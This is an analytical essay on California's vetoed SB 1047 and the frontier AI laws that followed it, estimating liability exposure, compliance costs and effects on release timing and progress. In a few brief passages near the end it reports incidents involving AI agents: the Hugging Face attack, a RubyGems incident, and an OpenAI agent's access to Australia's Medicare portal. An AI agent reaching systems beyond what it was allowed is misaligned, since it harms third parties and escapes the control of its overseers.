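The bill listed four considerations that were relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

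None of these was conclusive. A developer could have lost a case even if its protocol was as good as everyone else's, as can happen in ordinary negligence cases. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

The comparison with other developers would have given the established lab a useful guide, because it could have read its competitors' published protocols. The comparison would have helped less if the lab had trained the world's most powerful model, because no other developer would have been comparable. If the newcomer was a small company and the only developers with comparable models were five large ones, a court might have measured its protocol against theirs.

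A developer would have had to hire an auditor and report incidents within 72 hours, and taking reasonable care in general would not have excused a failure to do either. But without harm or an imminent threat, the likely remedy would have been an order to comply.

### What the bill added to negligence law

California developers could already be sued for carelessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argues on this basis that developers were already liable and that the bill would only have clarified their liability.

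That understates what the bill added. A negligence claim needs someone who was harmed, whereas the Attorney General could have acted without a victim. The bill also added fines and required developers to produce documents that lawyers could have used against them after a disaster, such as the statement assessing how a developer's own protocol might fail. A careful developer could have used the same documents in its defence.

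The bill might have helped private plaintiffs too, because it left their existing rights intact. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if its violation of a safety law caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A victim could have tried to invoke this presumption by showing a breach of SB 1047, even though the bill gave only the Attorney General a general right to sue for violations.

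SB 1047 would have increased the developer's exposure more where the existing claim was weaker. Suppose carelessness at the established lab leads to a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage. If existing law would have made the lab pay for that damage, SB 1047 would have added a fine of up to $50 million, raising the lab's exposure by up to 10%. If the lab would otherwise have escaped liability, the bill could have added the full $550 million.

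thezvi thought that a careless developer would probably "lose big" under existing law. This seems too confident, since courts had not settled how far a developer is responsible when a criminal misuses its model. The developer could argue that it owed the victim no duty, or that the criminal's choice was the real cause. SB 1047 would have weakened the first argument in a case brought by the state. It still required the developer to have caused or materially enabled the harm, and the official summary expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done it anyway.

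### Would uncertainty have slowed developers?

Opponents could argue that the bill would slow developers down even if the paperwork was cheap. Lawyers who did not know what a court would consider reasonable might advise delay, boards might hold back releases, and investors might demand a higher return for the risk. CalChamber warned of "substantial uncertainty around liability", but the Encina study behind the warning did not measure the effect of that uncertainty.

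An invented example shows when a delay would make financial sense. Suppose a court might require anything from 10 to 30 days of testing, with every length equally likely. Each extra day then lowers the chance that the court finds the testing inadequate by five percentage points. If p is the chance that the launch leads to a $500 million disaster, and the established lab would have to pay damages and a $50 million fine, an extra day saves it

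0.05 × p × $550 million

in expected liability. At p = 0.1%, that is $27,500. If a day's delay costs $1 million in lost sales, the lab should wait only if p is above about 3.6%, and most people would want a company to delay a launch that dangerous. If negligence law already made the lab liable for the damages, the bill adds only the fine, and the saving attributable to SB 1047 falls to $2,500 a day.

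The newcomer loses less by waiting. If a day's delay costs it $50,000, waiting makes sense once p reaches about 0.2%. But it would go bankrupt long before it paid $500 million, so the part of the penalty it couldn't pay would do little to deter it.

Companies do not always weigh risks this coolly. A lawyer may get blamed for a lawsuit but rarely for lost sales, and the executive who signs the compliance statement may want another week of checks. SB 1047 also had no procedure for asking the state whether a planned release was lawful. A licensing system would have been slower, but a licensed developer would have known that it could launch.

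The cost of legal advice is easier to estimate. Suppose outside lawyers charge $1,000 an hour to advise on what reasonable care requires, on top of the document reviews already counted in the earlier estimates. The established lab needs 100 to 3,000 hours, or $100,000 to $3 million, and the newcomer needs 200 to 1,500 hours, or $200,000 to $1.5 million. If the lawyers need 10 working days after the final test results, the newcomer launches 10 working days late. The established lab can start internal use up to 10 working days late and still release on time, because it has 30 working days between internal use and release.

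Economists do not seem to have published an event study of SB 1047 or its veto, which would compare share prices after an announcement with what the wider market would predict. Such a study would be hard to do well because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies, and Google's parent was worth about $2 trillion in September 2024. A $50 million cost is 0.0025% of that, far too little to notice among ordinary daily price changes.

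The closest study concerns President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which used the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, for some of its reporting rules. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, sorted companies into five groups by how often AI terms came up in their conference calls with analysts. Over the ten days after the order, shares in the group with the most AI talk did 1.84% worse than shares in the group with the least, after adjusting for market movements. The gap shrank when Shen excluded large companies.

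This fits the idea that investors dislike AI regulation, but it is one event, and other news in those ten days could have affected the same companies. The loss is also implausibly large as the cost of some reporting rules, since 1.84% of a $1 trillion company is $18.4 billion. If the order caused the drop, investors were probably reacting to the prospect of much stricter rules later.

Shen also found that large companies with high AI exposure earned roughly 0.7% to 1% a month more than standard financial models predict, and interpreted this as a premium for regulatory risk. But these returns come from 2009 to 2024, when many AI companies did much better than investors expected, so the extra returns could reflect good luck instead. Expected returns inferred from option prices showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Another method, meant to correct for omitted factors, gave mostly insignificant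 results.

A premium could still matter to a start-up. If investors wanted an extra percentage point a year on $300 million of funding, the start-up would pay $3 million a year, about as much as its most expensive audit. Shen's study does not show that SB 1047 would have had an effect that large.

Regulation may also favour companies that know how to deal with it. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is an event study of the European Union's April 2021 proposal for an AI law. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns around the announcement, and the effect was stronger for those with compliance experience. This finding supports the complaint made by newcomers more than the one made by established labs.

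Shutting down an AI service can cost much more than a new rule. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023. Italian companies with higher exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. These were mostly companies that might use AI rather than develop it. If a court had taken a popular model offline under SB 1047, the model's customers might have suffered a similar loss, but the study measured the effect of an actual ban, which is very different from the risk of a court order.

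### Open-weight models

Meta and other developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. SB 1047 would have held these developers to the same standard of care as developers of closed models, but they would have had fewer ways to meet it.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a $500 million cyberattack without safeguards, and refusals and monitoring cut this to 0.1%. A closed developer that uses both reduces the expected loss from $5 million to $500,000. If the developer publishes the weights, users can train away the refusals and run the model unmonitored, so the expected loss stays close to $5 million. A court would be more likely to call that risk unreasonable. But if the model is too weak to help with such an attack, publishing the weights doesn't increase this risk.

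Once Meta had released a model openly, a judge could have stopped it from distributing more copies but could not have recalled the ones people already had. The Attorney General would therefore have had a stronger reason to seek a court order before an open release than before a closed one.

The shutdown duty covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, which thezvi called a special exemption for open models. This limit addressed the complaint that open developers could not comply with the duty, but it did not excuse them from responsibility for harm.

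The August amendments gave more protection to people who fine-tune open models. Calvin explained that no state agency could change the new $10 million minimum, and that a person's own fine-tuning had to reach the full threshold. Work that someone else had already done on the model did not count. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations comes to $30 million, so responsibility would have fallen as follows:

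| Spending on fine-tuning | Operations | Who is the responsible developer? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10^24 | Original developer |
| $20 million | 2 × 10^25 | Original developer |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | Fine-tuner |

The middle row is awkward for Meta because another company could have spent $20 million changing Meta's model, and Meta would still have been responsible for the changed version. The first row assumes that a court would have ignored the drafting problem that seems to leave cheap fine-tuned copies out of the bill's list of derivatives.

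The maximum fine was unclear for developers whose fine-tuning exceeded the threshold. It was a percentage of the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model", and the bill did not specify whether this included the original training. If a company spent $40 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $500 million to train, 10% could mean $4 million or $54 million.

Calvin also pointed to a limit on developers' responsibility for modified models. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have caused or materially enabled the harm. This limit would have helped a company that published a model after a competitor had released an equally capable one. It would have been much less help to the developer of the most capable open model, which start-ups and researchers would most want.

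Meta had complained in June that the bill put unrealistic obligations on developers that publish their models. The bill no longer required developers to control other people's copies, and it required them to prevent only unreasonable risks. Neither limit would have helped Meta if its tests had shown that a model became dangerous once someone removed its safeguards. Meta might then have had to keep the weights private, even though a closed developer could have released the same model with monitoring.

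Start-ups and academics objected mainly because they depended on such models. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* argued that they could lose the chance to build on the latest and most capable ones. Supporters replied that almost none of these users would have had duties under the bill. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, Senator Wiener had already changed the bill to accommodate "the unique needs of the open source community". The bill also reserved one seat on the Board of Frontier Models for that community and two for academics. Calvin noted that CalCompute would move to the University of California to support academics' research.

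These replies only partly answer the objection. An exemption for fine-tuners is of little use if there is no new model to fine-tune, and the legislature had not yet funded CalCompute. Some of the criticism also came from outside the tech industry. Platformer reported that, shortly before the bill passed out of committee, eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it. But the start-ups' objection assumes that Meta would have stopped publishing its best models, and SB 1047 gave Meta a strong reason to do so only if those models were dangerous in other people's hands.

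## What later frontier AI laws show about cost and pace

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Experience with these laws can test some of the predictions people made in 2024, but only partly, because none of the laws requires a developer to complete a list of safety duties before it starts training, as SB 1047 would have.

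### Which of SB 1047's duties survived

Senator Wiener also wrote SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

In the table, a "large" developer is one that trains models with more than 10^26 operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU column covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which EU law presumes to pose a "systemic risk".

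| SB 1047 duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the model and write a protocol before training | No | No | No | No, but the developer must notify the European Commission once it knows a model will pass the threshold |
| Be able to shut the model down | No | No | No | No |
| Write and follow a safety plan | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Through a voluntary code of practice |
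| Assess severe risks before use or release | Partly: a large developer must follow its own published process | Partly | Partly | Yes, before release |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | In the version first passed, but apparently not in the final one | No | Not directly, but companies that sign the code promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
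| Report serious incidents | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes | Yes, "without undue delay" |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff | Yes, if large | No | Yes, if large | Not in these rules |

The state laws kept the duties that mostly involve producing documents and dropped most of those that could stop work. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists what California dropped: safety procedures before training, yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline, full shutdown and fines based on computing cost.

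New York came closest to testing the ban on unreasonable risk. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a provision SB 53 lacks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The bill also set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, according to the Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The amendments seem to have removed the ban, which would have been the best chance to learn how often such a rule stops a release.

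SB 53 was also weakened before it passed. Earlier drafts required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million and protected contractors who reported problems. The final law dropped the audits and the contractor protections and capped fines at $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. If developers end up spending little to comply with SB 53, that will be partly because legislators removed the provisions the industry expected to be expensive.

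Because of the $500 million revenue threshold, the newcomer needs no safety framework in California. When it releases a model, it has to publish a few basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. SB 1047 would have required the same company to write a full protocol before training. The EU has no such revenue exemption, and the newcomer's model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is 12 times the European threshold.

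The established lab has to follow all four sets of rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, warns that governments still disagree about key definitions and scope. Even lawyers can find the differences hard to track. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's anonymous reporting channel for staff, with monthly updates, as an improvement on California's SB 53, but the Assembly committee's summary of SB 53 already includes such a channel.

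### SB 53's first year

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as the release report, so a lab that already publishes one on time, as OpenAI did with Astra, has little to add.

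The rule has more effect on a lab that publishes late, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025. A large developer that did this in 2026 would have broken the law. To comply, it would have had to write faster or release later.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to satisfy all three states' laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI wrote that the state laws were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". This is good evidence that a company can meet much of all three laws with one set of documents, which was far from certain in 2024, when opponents expected every state to set its own rules.

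The Carnegie Endowment had similarly concluded in February that California and New York had aligned their rules closely enough to spare developers the "substantial additional compliance burden" that supporters of a federal override had predicted. It gave no estimate in hours or dollars, and New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Free-market groups have been surprisingly positive about SB 53. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also credits the law with leaving room for experimentation. Such groups usually object to expensive regulation, so their approval is modest evidence that SB 53 isn't very expensive. It doesn't support the duties that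 SB 53 left out, which they would probably have criticised.

Companies and trade groups reacted less consistently to SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed. Chamber of Progress opposed it, and CalChamber opposed it unless it was amended further, even though it no longer contained most of what they had called unworkable in SB 1047. This suggests that their opposition is a poor guide to a bill's cost. But the Assembly committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the previous week's amendments.

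The prediction that AI companies would leave California looks weaker after a year of SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the country. Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in the state with the most reason to worry about frontier AI rules. But investors knew SB 53 was a light law, though they might have invested even under a stricter one.

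*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists questions about SB 53 that California has yet to answer well, including how detailed a safety framework should be and which companies the law should cover. A demand for more detail would make frameworks more expensive even if the law didn't change. The report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one of its 13 authors has joined the state office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

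### California sues OpenAI

The year's most serious legal dispute concerned the attack on Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He called the attack one of at least 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

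Bonta relied on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law but mentions none under SB 53. This is unsurprising because a state official had already testified that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

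Opponents feared that SB 1047 would let the state seek court orders before a disaster, but Bonta has sued without it, over an attack that came nowhere near critical harm. If he wins, developers already face such orders under existing law, and SB 1047 would have added less than opponents feared. If the judge decides that a public nuisance claim doesn't cover the testing of AI models, the bill would have given the state a power it otherwise lacks.

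SB 1047 would also have made the state's investigation easier. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Under the bill, Bonta could have asked for OpenAI's full protocol and its latest audit report, and refusing would itself have been a violation. Handing over finished documents costs a company very little, but it could lose a lot of money in court because of what they contain.

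The case also shows that courts are likely to affect development slowly. Bonta sued four months after the attack. OpenAI had paused training in September and resumed it more than six weeks before the suit.

SB 53 contains no ban, but it requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so it is hard to tell whether the law has held back a release. If the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53 contained the rule that led it to slow Astra's development, OpenAI would have broken the law by ignoring that rule and could have been fined up to $1 million. That is little compared with the value of a flagship model, so OpenAI's own policy and fear of another incident probably mattered far more to the delay.

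### What complying with SB 53 might cost

The Assembly committee's list of SB 53's duties is detailed enough to estimate their cost as for SB 1047, at $200 an hour. Suppose the established lab needs 240 to 1,600 hours for its framework, half as many as for SB 1047's protocol, because SB 53 lets developers describe their own approach and does not require a shutdown plan. Suppose it also releases four models a year, each needing 20 to 100 extra hours on the system card, and sends the state four summaries of the risks of internal use, each taking 40 to 250 hours.

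The estimates for incident reports carry over from SB 1047 and are probably too high, because SB 53 covers fewer incidents. The estimate for the staff channel and records also carries over for the established lab, but the newcomer needs only 50 to 200 hours because it doesn't have to run a channel. The newcomer spends another 10 to 40 hours on the basic facts it has to publish.

| Yearly cost of SB 53 | Established lab, low | Established lab, high | Newcomer, low | Newcomer, high |
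|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | $48,000 | $320,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Reports at release | $16,000 | $80,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Summaries of internal risks | $32,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Incident reports | $20,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Staff channel, notices and records | $30,000 | $520,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $32,000 | $190,000 |
| Share of the run's computing cost | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.16% |

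These figures are based on assumed hours, and a company's actual costs might be quite different. The law firm ZwillGen, for example, expected that some companies might have to overhaul their transparency and risk policies, though it advises on such work and so has a reason to expect a lot of it. The estimates also leave out testing. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe any tests. A lab that tests more because it has to publish the results would spend more than these estimates show.

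Complying with each additional state's law should cost less than complying with the first. If New York's and Illinois's laws each add 10% to 25% of the cost of complying with SB 53, together they would cost the established lab another $29,000 to $760,000 a year, not counting the audit Illinois requires. That audit could easily cost more than everything else in the three state laws combined.

SB 53 doesn't delay either company in this example, because both can write their reports while they prepare the launch and neither has to show the state anything before training. But that results from how California drafted SB 53, so it doesn't show whether the newcomer would have finished SB 1047's protocol in time.

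### Releases that governments delayed

The clearest recent American case of a government delaying frontier models, the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, involved no frontier AI law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department, citing national security risks, used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend the models.

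The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI that month to limit the release of its next model. In both cases, informal negotiations ended the restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a law.

For a developer, the unpredictability may be worse than the delay. Anthropic could have planned around a fixed 19-day testing period, but it had already launched Fable 5 when the order came. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute similarly complains that informal national security reviews are risky for a wealthy AI company and "impossible" for a start-up that publishes its models, in an essay quoted in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*. SB 1047 would not have protected developers from such an order, because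 a California law cannot limit federal export controls.

There is much more data from Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to investigate why some arrived late or not at all. It found that 11% of the models (about 41) reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% (about 26) for the UK, as Figueiredo reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026).

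AI companies do sometimes keep products out of a place because of its laws, as Andreessen Horowitz said in 2024. But the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. SB 1047 had no rules on personal data, so most of the European delays are little evidence of how it would have affected AI companies.

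The AI Act's clean record also deserves some caution. Its duties for the largest models had applied for only about ten months of the eight years studied, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers was not due to begin until August 2026. Companies may also have complied loosely. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software-sharing service RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU about its agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal. The institute thinks unclear drafting may be part of the reason.

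The causes of these delays are also uncertain, because a company can blame regulation for a launch it postponed for several reasons. Fortune (2025) listed products from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple that arrived late in Europe, and attributed all of them to European law. A shortage of computing power or slow translation might explain some of the delays. John Lidiard, one of GovAI's authors, made a weaker claim, telling Euronews (2026) that European rules had "sometimes" led companies to delay.

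Delaying a release in one region loses the company sales and makes its customers wait, but it need not slow the technology. OpenAI could keep Sora, its video generator, out of Europe while its researchers in San Francisco worked on the next version. SB 1047 would have differed in this respect because it covered internal use by staff in California.

### Has the frontier slowed down?

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. The best score rose by about 14 to 15 points a year from 2024 and kept roughly that pace into September 2026, with no visible slowdown after SB 53 took effect in January.

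This counts against anyone who expected a transparency law to stop progress, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. A delay converts into the index like this:

points lost = points per year ÷ 52 × weeks of delay × share of research that stops

If the index rises 15 points a year, stopping all research for one week would reduce that year's gain by about 0.3 points. Losing about three and a half weeks of research would reduce it from 15 points to 14. A law could therefore have stopped every frontier lab for three weeks, and the index would still have risen at a rate within the range that Epoch AI reports.

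Most of the delays that SB 1047 might have caused would have been even harder to see. The established lab's staff could have received a new model up to 14 working days (2.8 weeks) late, but they would have kept working with the previous one. If the new model made them 10% faster, the delay would have lost them about a tenth of their research in that period, or 0.08 points, compared with about 0.8 points if all their research had stopped. Delaying only the public release would lose no points under this formula, although the model would enter the index later.

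The index also tracks the best model in the world, so one company's delay may barely affect it if a competitor releases a similar model. If one lab had to delay a model scoring 160 by four weeks from 1 June, and another lab released one scoring 159.5 on 8 June, the frontier would be only half a point lower for most of June than without the delay, though the delayed lab might lose many customers.

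Even a perfect index could not show what would have happened without SB 53. Developers spent far more on computing in 2026 than in 2024 and had better AI systems to help with their research. Either change could have sped up progress enough to hide a slowdown caused by regulation, while OpenAI's decisions to pause training would have slowed it. An economist would look for similar companies that the law did not cover, but all the leading American labs do business in California. Chinese labs make a poor comparison because American export controls limit their access to chips.

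January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, is also an imperfect baseline for measuring its impact. Newsom signed the law the previous September, and all five of the leading American labs had published some kind of safety framework by then. If the law changed their behaviour, some of the change came before January.

The steady trend is even weaker evidence about SB 1047, since SB 53 has neither SB 1047's pre-training duties nor its ban on unreasonable risk. If those duties had delayed the start of a training run at the leading lab by ten weeks, and the lab's other research had stopped too, it would have fallen up to 2.9 points behind its own schedule. It would have fallen much less behind if its researchers had spent the time on smaller experiments.
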